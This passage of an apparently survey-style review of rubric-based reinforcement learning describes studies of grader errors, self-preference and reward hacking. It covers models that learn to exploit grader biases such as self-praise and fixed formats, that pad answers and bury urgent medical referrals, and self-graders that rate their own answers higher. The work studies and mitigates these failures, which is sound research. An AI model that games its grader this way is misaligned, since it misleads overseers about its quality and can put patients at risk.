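GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The grading instructions already said that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, so repeating that rule is unlikely to solve the first problem. Splitting criteria that have several parts into single requirements might help, although the study didn't test this. Splitting would not help with the other two problems, which can occur even when a criterion asks for only one thing.

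### A warning sign without a grader

Checking every answer with three expensive models isn't always possible. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which compares how the model writes with and without the rubric. The program shows the model the rubric $C$ and samples ten answers $o$ to each prompt $x$. It then calculates how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

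$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

The log probabilities are averaged per token, so long answers don't dominate. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with the rubric.

This works because the model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. Before training, the panel gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers to medical questions a score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

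In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak grader, both peaked in the middle of training, but the training reward ended at or near its highest point. Stopping when $\Delta$ peaked would therefore have avoided most of the later decline. The method still needs a good rubric, and it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. Such problems affected even the runs with the strong grader.

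### Credit for missing content

The most extreme grading mistake is to give credit for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

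One test of how often graders credit generic statements used 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything needed to meet that criterion and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's grades. These rates may not apply to ordinary answers, because training had already pushed the model towards answers that these graders accept, and some of the original credit may have been undeserved.

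MetaRubric has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts:

$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{satisfied}},\ u_k^{\text{present}},\ u_k^{\text{supported}})$$

In the stent example, the score for presence should be close to zero, so the response would no longer earn credit if the grader wrongly judged the criterion satisfied. For most tasks, a small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, which checks that the response contains specific facts. Between training stages, the method rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails.

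MetaRubric raised three small models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. The largest gain reflects the weak baseline more than the new rewards. Gemma-e2b scored 51.6% with GRPO and 72.0% with MetaRubric, but 70.8% with Dr. GRPO, another version of the training algorithm. On HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria, the gains over GRPO were only 2.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the checks for presence and support lowered one model's score on these criteria by 1.2 points, which could be chance because each setting was run only once.

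### Which mistakes a model learns to exploit

In real training, a grader has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a grader in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer normally, and a second copy added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained a particular feature. They tested four features, which were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format.

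Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, but it started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how often the feature the grader favoured already appeared in good answers. On VerInstruct, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model began exploiting it around step 478. The same relationship held on HealthBench. A grader's preference for long answers may be especially easy to exploit because more complete answers are often longer.

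The model also exploited the format bonus more slowly after discovering it. It could produce that format in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training Qwen3-4B with the ordinary grader raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding a fixed bonus of 0.5 for self-praise during training instead lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1. A real grader's biases are probably weaker and less consistent than this bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how often such damage happens in practice. It also isn't evidence about self-grading, because the researchers added the preference for self-praise themselves.

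Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking by comparing early and late answers in training logs. Without access to the hidden scores, the better version of the agent detected reward hacking in all six runs. It estimated that the hacking began inside the researchers' estimated range or within a few steps of it. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

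### Training on part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues try to make grading mistakes harder to exploit by randomly removing a share of the criteria from each prompt's reward at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to disrupt answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the method drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the lead's standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so broad improvement produces a steadier signal than a large gain on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

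GPT-4o-mini graded three Qwen3 models during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them on different benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude gave them late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and benchmark | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
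| 1.7B, HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, the 8B model with the full rubric peaked at 67.5 near step 200, well above any of its scores in the table, then lost more than 21 points by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it still lost 16 points. Anyone who can occasionally check the model with a stronger grader would therefore do better to stop training at the peak.

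Without such checks, dropout is attractive because it requires no extra grading. Removing similar criteria together worked even better. If two criteria reward nearly the same thing and the method drops each independently half of the time, at least one remains three quarters of the time. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ lowered the 8B model's late score on HealthBench Hard from 28.2 to 27.0, perhaps because some of those differences came from grading mistakes.

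### Self-preference with separate criteria

All these training experiments used a separate model as the grader. Self-grading adds the risk of self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own answers higher than they deserve. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent it. They used a ratio based on false passes:

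$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the grader's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

If a grader passes 30% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 20% of those that other models' answers fail, the ratio is 1.5. Dividing the two rates cancels out the grader's general leniency. The comparison covered 12 graders, five of which appear below. On IFEval, a program can check each criterion, such as using no commas. On LiveCodeBench, each criterion is a software test. HealthBench has no such objective check, so the comparison used the majority verdict of five models as the reference.

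| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |

Grading against separate criteria doesn't eliminate self-preference, even when the criteria are objective. The effect is uneven, though, and several graders were harsher on their own HealthBench answers than on those of other models. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is probably so large because it accepted very few of other models' failures, which made the denominator tiny; 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and criteria with negative points were especially vulnerable. A majority vote of several graders reduced the bias on IFEval without removing it.

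*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, September 2026), a medical study, found a more consistent bias by models towards their own answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

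Removing the rubric barely changed the average, which was 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. This is weak evidence about detailed criteria because the rubric consisted of five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and the models didn't have to follow their scores when ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. The planned physician review was not yet complete, so it isn't known whose rankings were closer to clinical judgement.

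### Favouritism or difficult questions

A grader may accept its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism towards its own answers by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader is only guessing, it should choose the other model's wrong answer over the correct one as often as it chooses its own.

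Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, a difference of 23.3 points. Real self-preference therefore seems to exist, but it is much smaller than the raw figures and varies widely. The judges were mostly older models choosing between two answers, so the 90% figure may not apply to newer models or to grading against separate criteria. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference in grading against criteria remained after they controlled for difficulty.

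Models may also give their own answers higher marks because those answers are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Seven of the models gave their own selections higher average marks. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks.

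Quality can't explain the medical result in the same way, because Ansari and colleagues compared how different models ranked the same answer. Each model may instead have ranked answers higher when they were in its own style, which the story task had removed. The models may also apply different standards to medical answers, in which case each would rank an answer written to its own standards higher.

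Telling a grader who wrote something can itself bias the grade. In the story task, graders scored a selection about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Hiding authorship is still a sensible precaution, but it doesn't eliminate self-preference.

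### What carries over to self-grading

When a model grades its own answers and gives them all the same bonus, the bonus cancels out in GRPO, as general leniency does. This self-preference matters more when training compares the model's answers with those of other models, or keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold.

Shared mistakes are a bigger concern, because they can affect some answers in a group and not others. Suppose a model wrongly treats ibuprofen as safe with blood thinners. When it grades itself, it may reward answers that contain this error and penalise those that warn against the combination. An outside grader with different gaps in its knowledge would not make the same mistake. False credit has much the same effect on training whether it comes from favouritism or ignorance, so the findings of Roytburg and colleagues are less reassuring for self-improvement than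 for comparisons between models.

Training reinforces a grader's mistakes whether the grader is a separate model or the model being trained, so the problem found with weak outside graders should also affect self-graders, though the published error rates may not transfer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested graders on medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts, compared with 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Yet when Goel and colleagues had a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B grade its own research plans, with more detailed instructions, experts preferred the plans it wrote after training. Ye and colleagues also found that gains from self-grading held up under a stronger grader. A lenient self-grader can therefore still be useful, at least for a while.

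Rubric Dropout and the self-internalization gap could both be used in a self-grading loop, since neither needs a stronger model. Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. tested them only with outside graders. A model that grades itself changes as it trains, and neither method would correct the errors it fails to notice.

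## Missing criteria and wrong weights

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can score the worse of two answers higher, because the rubric may leave out something important or give it too little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, where grading mistakes were relatively rare.

### Higher scores, worse answers

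The panel of three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. When judging without the rubrics, they also scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
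|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubric-free judges are models too, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers got worse. Their instructions also favoured the original model's style by requiring them to score a shorter, fully accurate answer above one with many items, several of them wrong. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but other instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

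Using a stronger grader made the drop in the overall mark smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the mark fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The reversal was also milder on HealthBench's questions, where the overall mark fell by only 0.24. Excluding ties, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of these questions, while judges without rubrics preferred the original on 57%.

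### What to include and what to avoid

One possible cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, such as a dose or a warning, rather than what it avoids, such as a false claim or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, the first kind, held 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria held 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

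This imbalance is easy to create because someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or bore the reader.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

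Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was not linked to how many of these criteria an answer met. The longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because they make them more carelessly, but a patient reading one still sees more false statements.

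All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, so they can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused. Still, the imbalance would help explain why communication scores also fell in MuSeR and in Ye and colleagues' self-grading experiment.

For example, suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has nine presence-based criteria and one that requires the answer to make no false claims, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer meets five of the nine and the accuracy criterion, so it scores 6/10. A long answer meets eight of the nine but fails the accuracy criterion because it says that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners, so it scores 8/10. Training then makes answers like the long one more likely, even though the grader applied every criterion correctly.

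Increasing the weight on accuracy would help here only if it were more than three times the weight on each other criterion. Adding more criteria that check whether something is present could require an even larger weight.

### When easy criteria outweigh important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a standard weighted rubric. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, agreed on by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user (appropriateness).

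In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text. In another case, the model didn't advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters into its reply.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to find out what the reward encouraged. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are negligible. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still earn a higher reward.

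The rubric caused only part of the fall in appropriateness. The model may also have learned to exploit a lenient grader. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training grader passed the trained model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evaluation's main judge, failed it. Before training, this happened on about a quarter of the criteria.

The effect also varied by subject. Appropriateness, or a comparable measure, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In rubric-free comparisons of medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. Disagreement this large is a good reason not to rely on a single rubric-free judge.

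### Equal weights, unequal influence

Criteria with the same weight can affect the total by different amounts if the grader gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Suppose its score for "advises taking the medicine with food" is 30 points higher when an answer meets the criterion, but its score for "makes no false claim" is only 4 points higher, because false claims are harder to spot. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the total 7.5 times as much as meeting the second.

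Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, rescaled every criterion so that meeting it was worth the same number of points. With Mistral-7B as the grader, this correction lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling a criterion that the grader can barely judge also magnifies the random errors in its score.

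Their alternative caps how far any one criterion can separate two answers, with the caps estimated from the current group's scores. It ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared, but they counted a ranking as correct if answers meeting more criteria ranked higher. The correct ranking would therefore still put the long answer about ibuprofen above the short one.

### Vetoes

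A veto prevents an answer from making up for a serious failure with easier criteria. *CARE* (2026) describes a simple version, which multiplies the ordinary score $R$ by the verdicts on a set $V$ of criteria meant to prevent reward hacking:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{k \in V} s_k$$

If the answer violates any of these criteria, one of the verdicts is 0, which makes the reward 0. With a veto on false claims, the long answer about ibuprofen would score 0 and the short one would still score 0.6. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, limits the penalty to the dimension that contains the violated criterion.

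A veto can also remove information that training needs. If all four answers to a prompt contain a false claim, they all score 0, so GRPO can't learn from their other differences. The original model in the medical experiment met only 36% of the criteria on correctness. If each answer independently had a 36% chance of passing such a veto, all four would fail about 17% of the time. This would happen more often on hard questions where the answers make the same mistake.

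*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly softer veto for questions about images. The reward becomes zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, additional criteria can raise the score. On average across 15 benchmarks, the method beat training on verifiable final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The method also changed how the grader checked each criterion, so these gains don't measure the effect of the veto alone.

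Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared strict and gradual versions directly. Their method, GEAR, records which criteria depend on others. For example, "adapts the advice to the patient's other medicines" makes sense only if the answer first asks about those medicines. If $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left[\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right]$$

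where the product covers the criteria $j$ on which $i$ depends. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that remains if the answer doesn't meet criterion $j$, set to 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition.

Suppose the model writes that its advice "takes your other medicines into account" without asking about them. The grader gives 0.9 for adapting the advice and 0.1 for asking. With a strong dependency, the score for adapting drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A strict rule would reduce it to zero.

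The table shows average scores on three benchmarks, covering health, writing and law, after training with each rule.

| Way of combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Gradual dependencies (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict dependencies did worse than the plain sum, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. Vetoes carry a similar risk, at least when the grader is unreliable. GEAR has a different weakness because it needs a correct map of the dependencies for every prompt. It also can't help with two unrelated criteria, such as accuracy and advice about food.

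### One group of criteria at a time

Another way to stop completeness from hiding poor accuracy is to train on the two at different times. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and uses only one of these five groups in each stage of training.

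| Model | Weighted sum | Alternating groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The order of the groups also mattered. When the researchers tried each group on 30% of the data before choosing the next one, Qwen3-4B reached 0.746, compared with 0.712 for an average fixed order. The search chose every group equally often, so the gain came from the order alone.

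Lan and colleagues explain the advantage by showing that a combined score varies less between answers than the score for a single group, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.16 to 0.20. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out a uniformly smaller spread. The results also come from HealthBench's own rubrics, and scores of this kind can rise while answers get worse. The reward trains the model for completeness but doesn't discourage false claims.

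### Separate normalisation

Instead of changing the schedule, a program can keep the rewards apart until after it has compared the answers. *GDPO* (2026) presents a version of GRPO that calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{R_{ik} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

Here $R_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s score on reward $k$. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Suppose there are two rewards, for accuracy and completeness, and the model writes four answers.

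| Answer | Accurate | Complete | Ordinary advantage | Separate advantages, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The first three answers have the same total, so ordinary GRPO treats them alike. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards before normalising them always loses this kind of difference. Normalising each reward separately favours the accurate answer because accuracy is rarer in this group. *Decomposer* (2026) uses separate normalisation for a related reason, because rewards with a large spread can otherwise dominate the total.

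*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately and reports that models calling software tools learn both correctness and format better as a result. With a rubric, though, the same arithmetic could magnify grading errors. If the grader mistakenly marks one of four answers as accurate and the other three as inaccurate, the mismarked answer gets an advantage of +1.73 for accuracy.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) normalises the scores for each criterion separately, then gives more weight to the ability in which the model is weakest. The method improved answers to scientific questions by up to 7.4 points over the untrained model. It also prompts the model to practise its weakest ability during training, so the way scores are combined accounts for only part of the gain.

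### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a repair called ProRubric, which borrows the idea of a medical protocol whose steps must all be done properly. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

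$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} q_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

$W_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$, ignoring their signs, and $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ or, for a penalty, avoids the fault. In a group of four equal criteria, an answer that meets only one earns nothing, while an answer that meets three gains the whole group's weight by meeting the fourth.

Each group also has a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains. In practice, the grader reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points but barely changed the weighted sum.

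The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
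| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that how verdicts are combined matters. But no version of the reward recovered half of the loss, so missing criteria and grading errors may well account for much of the rest.

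A grader that read the full list of criteria and returned one overall mark did about as well as ProRubric in medicine, and much better than one that scored each criterion and added up the verdicts. This casts doubt on the idea that separate scoring makes self-improvement work, though the criteria themselves may still be useful. In science, however, the overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

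ProRubric still leaves the model well below its untrained level of appropriateness. The score falls more slowly than with the weighted sum, reaching 50.3 instead of 35.9 after 50 training steps, but it keeps falling. Answers also grow from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters. One reason is that the program still adds up the groups' scores, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing another.

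In the ibuprofen example, the grouping of the criteria can change which answer wins. One possible grouping puts the accuracy criterion in a safety group with three others and divides the remaining six into two groups of three. If the short answer completes only the safety group, it scores 4/10. The long answer fails the safety group because it makes a false claim, and it also omits one item. If that item is in another group, the long answer completes only the third group and scores 3/10. If the item is in the safety group, the long answer completes both of the other groups and wins with 6/10.

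Fine-tuning the same model on the example answers released with the training rubrics is much simpler and did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3, with a HealthBench score similar to ProRubric's. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left accuracy almost unchanged. A model improving without such example answers couldn't use this method.

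### Searching for missing criteria

ProRubric mostly reorganises criteria that already exist. RubricArmor, a method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced in October, looks for the missing ones before training starts. It begins with a rubric that a model has written from the prompt and then repeats two steps:

1. **Attack:** The model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
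2. **Repair:** The model revises the rubric to catch the defect. The new version must give the bad answer a lower score, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still intact.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. The repair process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

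Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini applied them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Model describes possible defects but writes no answers | 71.69% |
| Model writes answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
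| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Neither half of the attack was enough by itself. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric added only 1.6 points, perhaps because some of the defects it reported were not real. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria and not simply from more of them. Stronger rubric writers sometimes gained much less. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

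The researchers then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Before training | Rubric written from the prompt | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
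| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Even the unrepaired rubrics improved these overall comparisons, so the reversal seen in medicine does not always occur. It may be less likely in ordinary chat, where one false statement or buried warning usually matters less. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage over the best competing method was only about 0.3 points, a small gain for several rounds of model calls per prompt.

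RubricArmor also depends on how capable its model is. In these experiments, the same Gemini model wrote the defective answers, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubrics, so the repaired rubrics would probably still miss defects that Gemini fails to recognise. The quality judge can also mistake a valid answer for a defective one, and the repaired rubric would then penalise good answers.

The two repairs address different weaknesses, and their published scores aren't comparable because they measure different things. RubricArmor rewards the share of criteria that an answer meets, so even if it added the accuracy criterion to an ibuprofen rubric that lacked it, the long answer would still win by 8/10 to 6/10. ProRubric could penalize the false claim more heavily, but only if a criterion or failure clause covered it. Using RubricArmor to find the criteria and ProRubric to combine them might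 therefore work better than either method alone, though neither study tested this.

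## Why gains level off or reverse over repeated rounds

Better rubrics can slow the damage from long training, as ProRubric did, but repeated training rounds cause problems of their own. Quality can level off, or it can rise and then collapse. The average score can also keep rising while the model loses the ability to solve some kinds of problem. A single run can have more than one of these problems, but they have different causes.

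### The plateau

Self-training shrinks the generation–verification gap. Once a model has learned to write on its first attempt the answer it would have chosen from several, choosing no longer helps. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) put this idea into equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*.

They track two quantities. $U_s$ is the model's average uncertainty about the answers it writes, and $U_v$ is its average uncertainty about the answers it chooses. Uncertainty here is the negative log probability of an answer, so lower values count as better. To choose, the model scores several attempts, discards those below a threshold and keeps the most probable of the rest, adjusted for length. The equations assume that the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both kinds of improvement:

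$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

Here $t$ is training time, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast writing and choosing improve, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. The constant $k$ sets how strongly the gap drives improvement, and $b$ allows improvement to stop before the gap has closed. As writing catches up with choosing, the gap shrinks and progress slows. Uncertainty then falls exponentially towards a limit that depends on the initial gap $G_0$:

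$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

Suppose uncertainty starts at 1.0 for written answers and 0.8 for chosen ones, and $b$ is zero. If choosing never improves ($\beta = 0$), uncertainty for written answers falls to 0.8 and stops there. If choosing improves half as fast as writing, both end at 0.6, because uncertainty for chosen answers also falls while written answers catch up. The limit on improvement therefore depends on how good the grader is at the start and how much it improves over the rounds.

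Over ten passes of self-training, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition maths and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Exponential curves fitted the changes in uncertainty well ($R^2$ above 0.9), but this is weak evidence for the explanation because many processes that slow down produce similar curves. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than a version that had not, as the equations would predict.

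If the grader limits how much a model can improve, better answers from outside should raise that limit. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the chosen answers with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by 3.4 points on competition maths but lowered it by 0.8 points on GSM8K, where self-training had already brought the model close to DeepSeek's level. The stage of training at which they added the outside answers made little difference.

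The equations don't account for correctness. A model can become more certain of wrong answers, and this would count as improvement under $U_s$. The equations also allow only a plateau, so they can't explain why accuracy sometimes falls.
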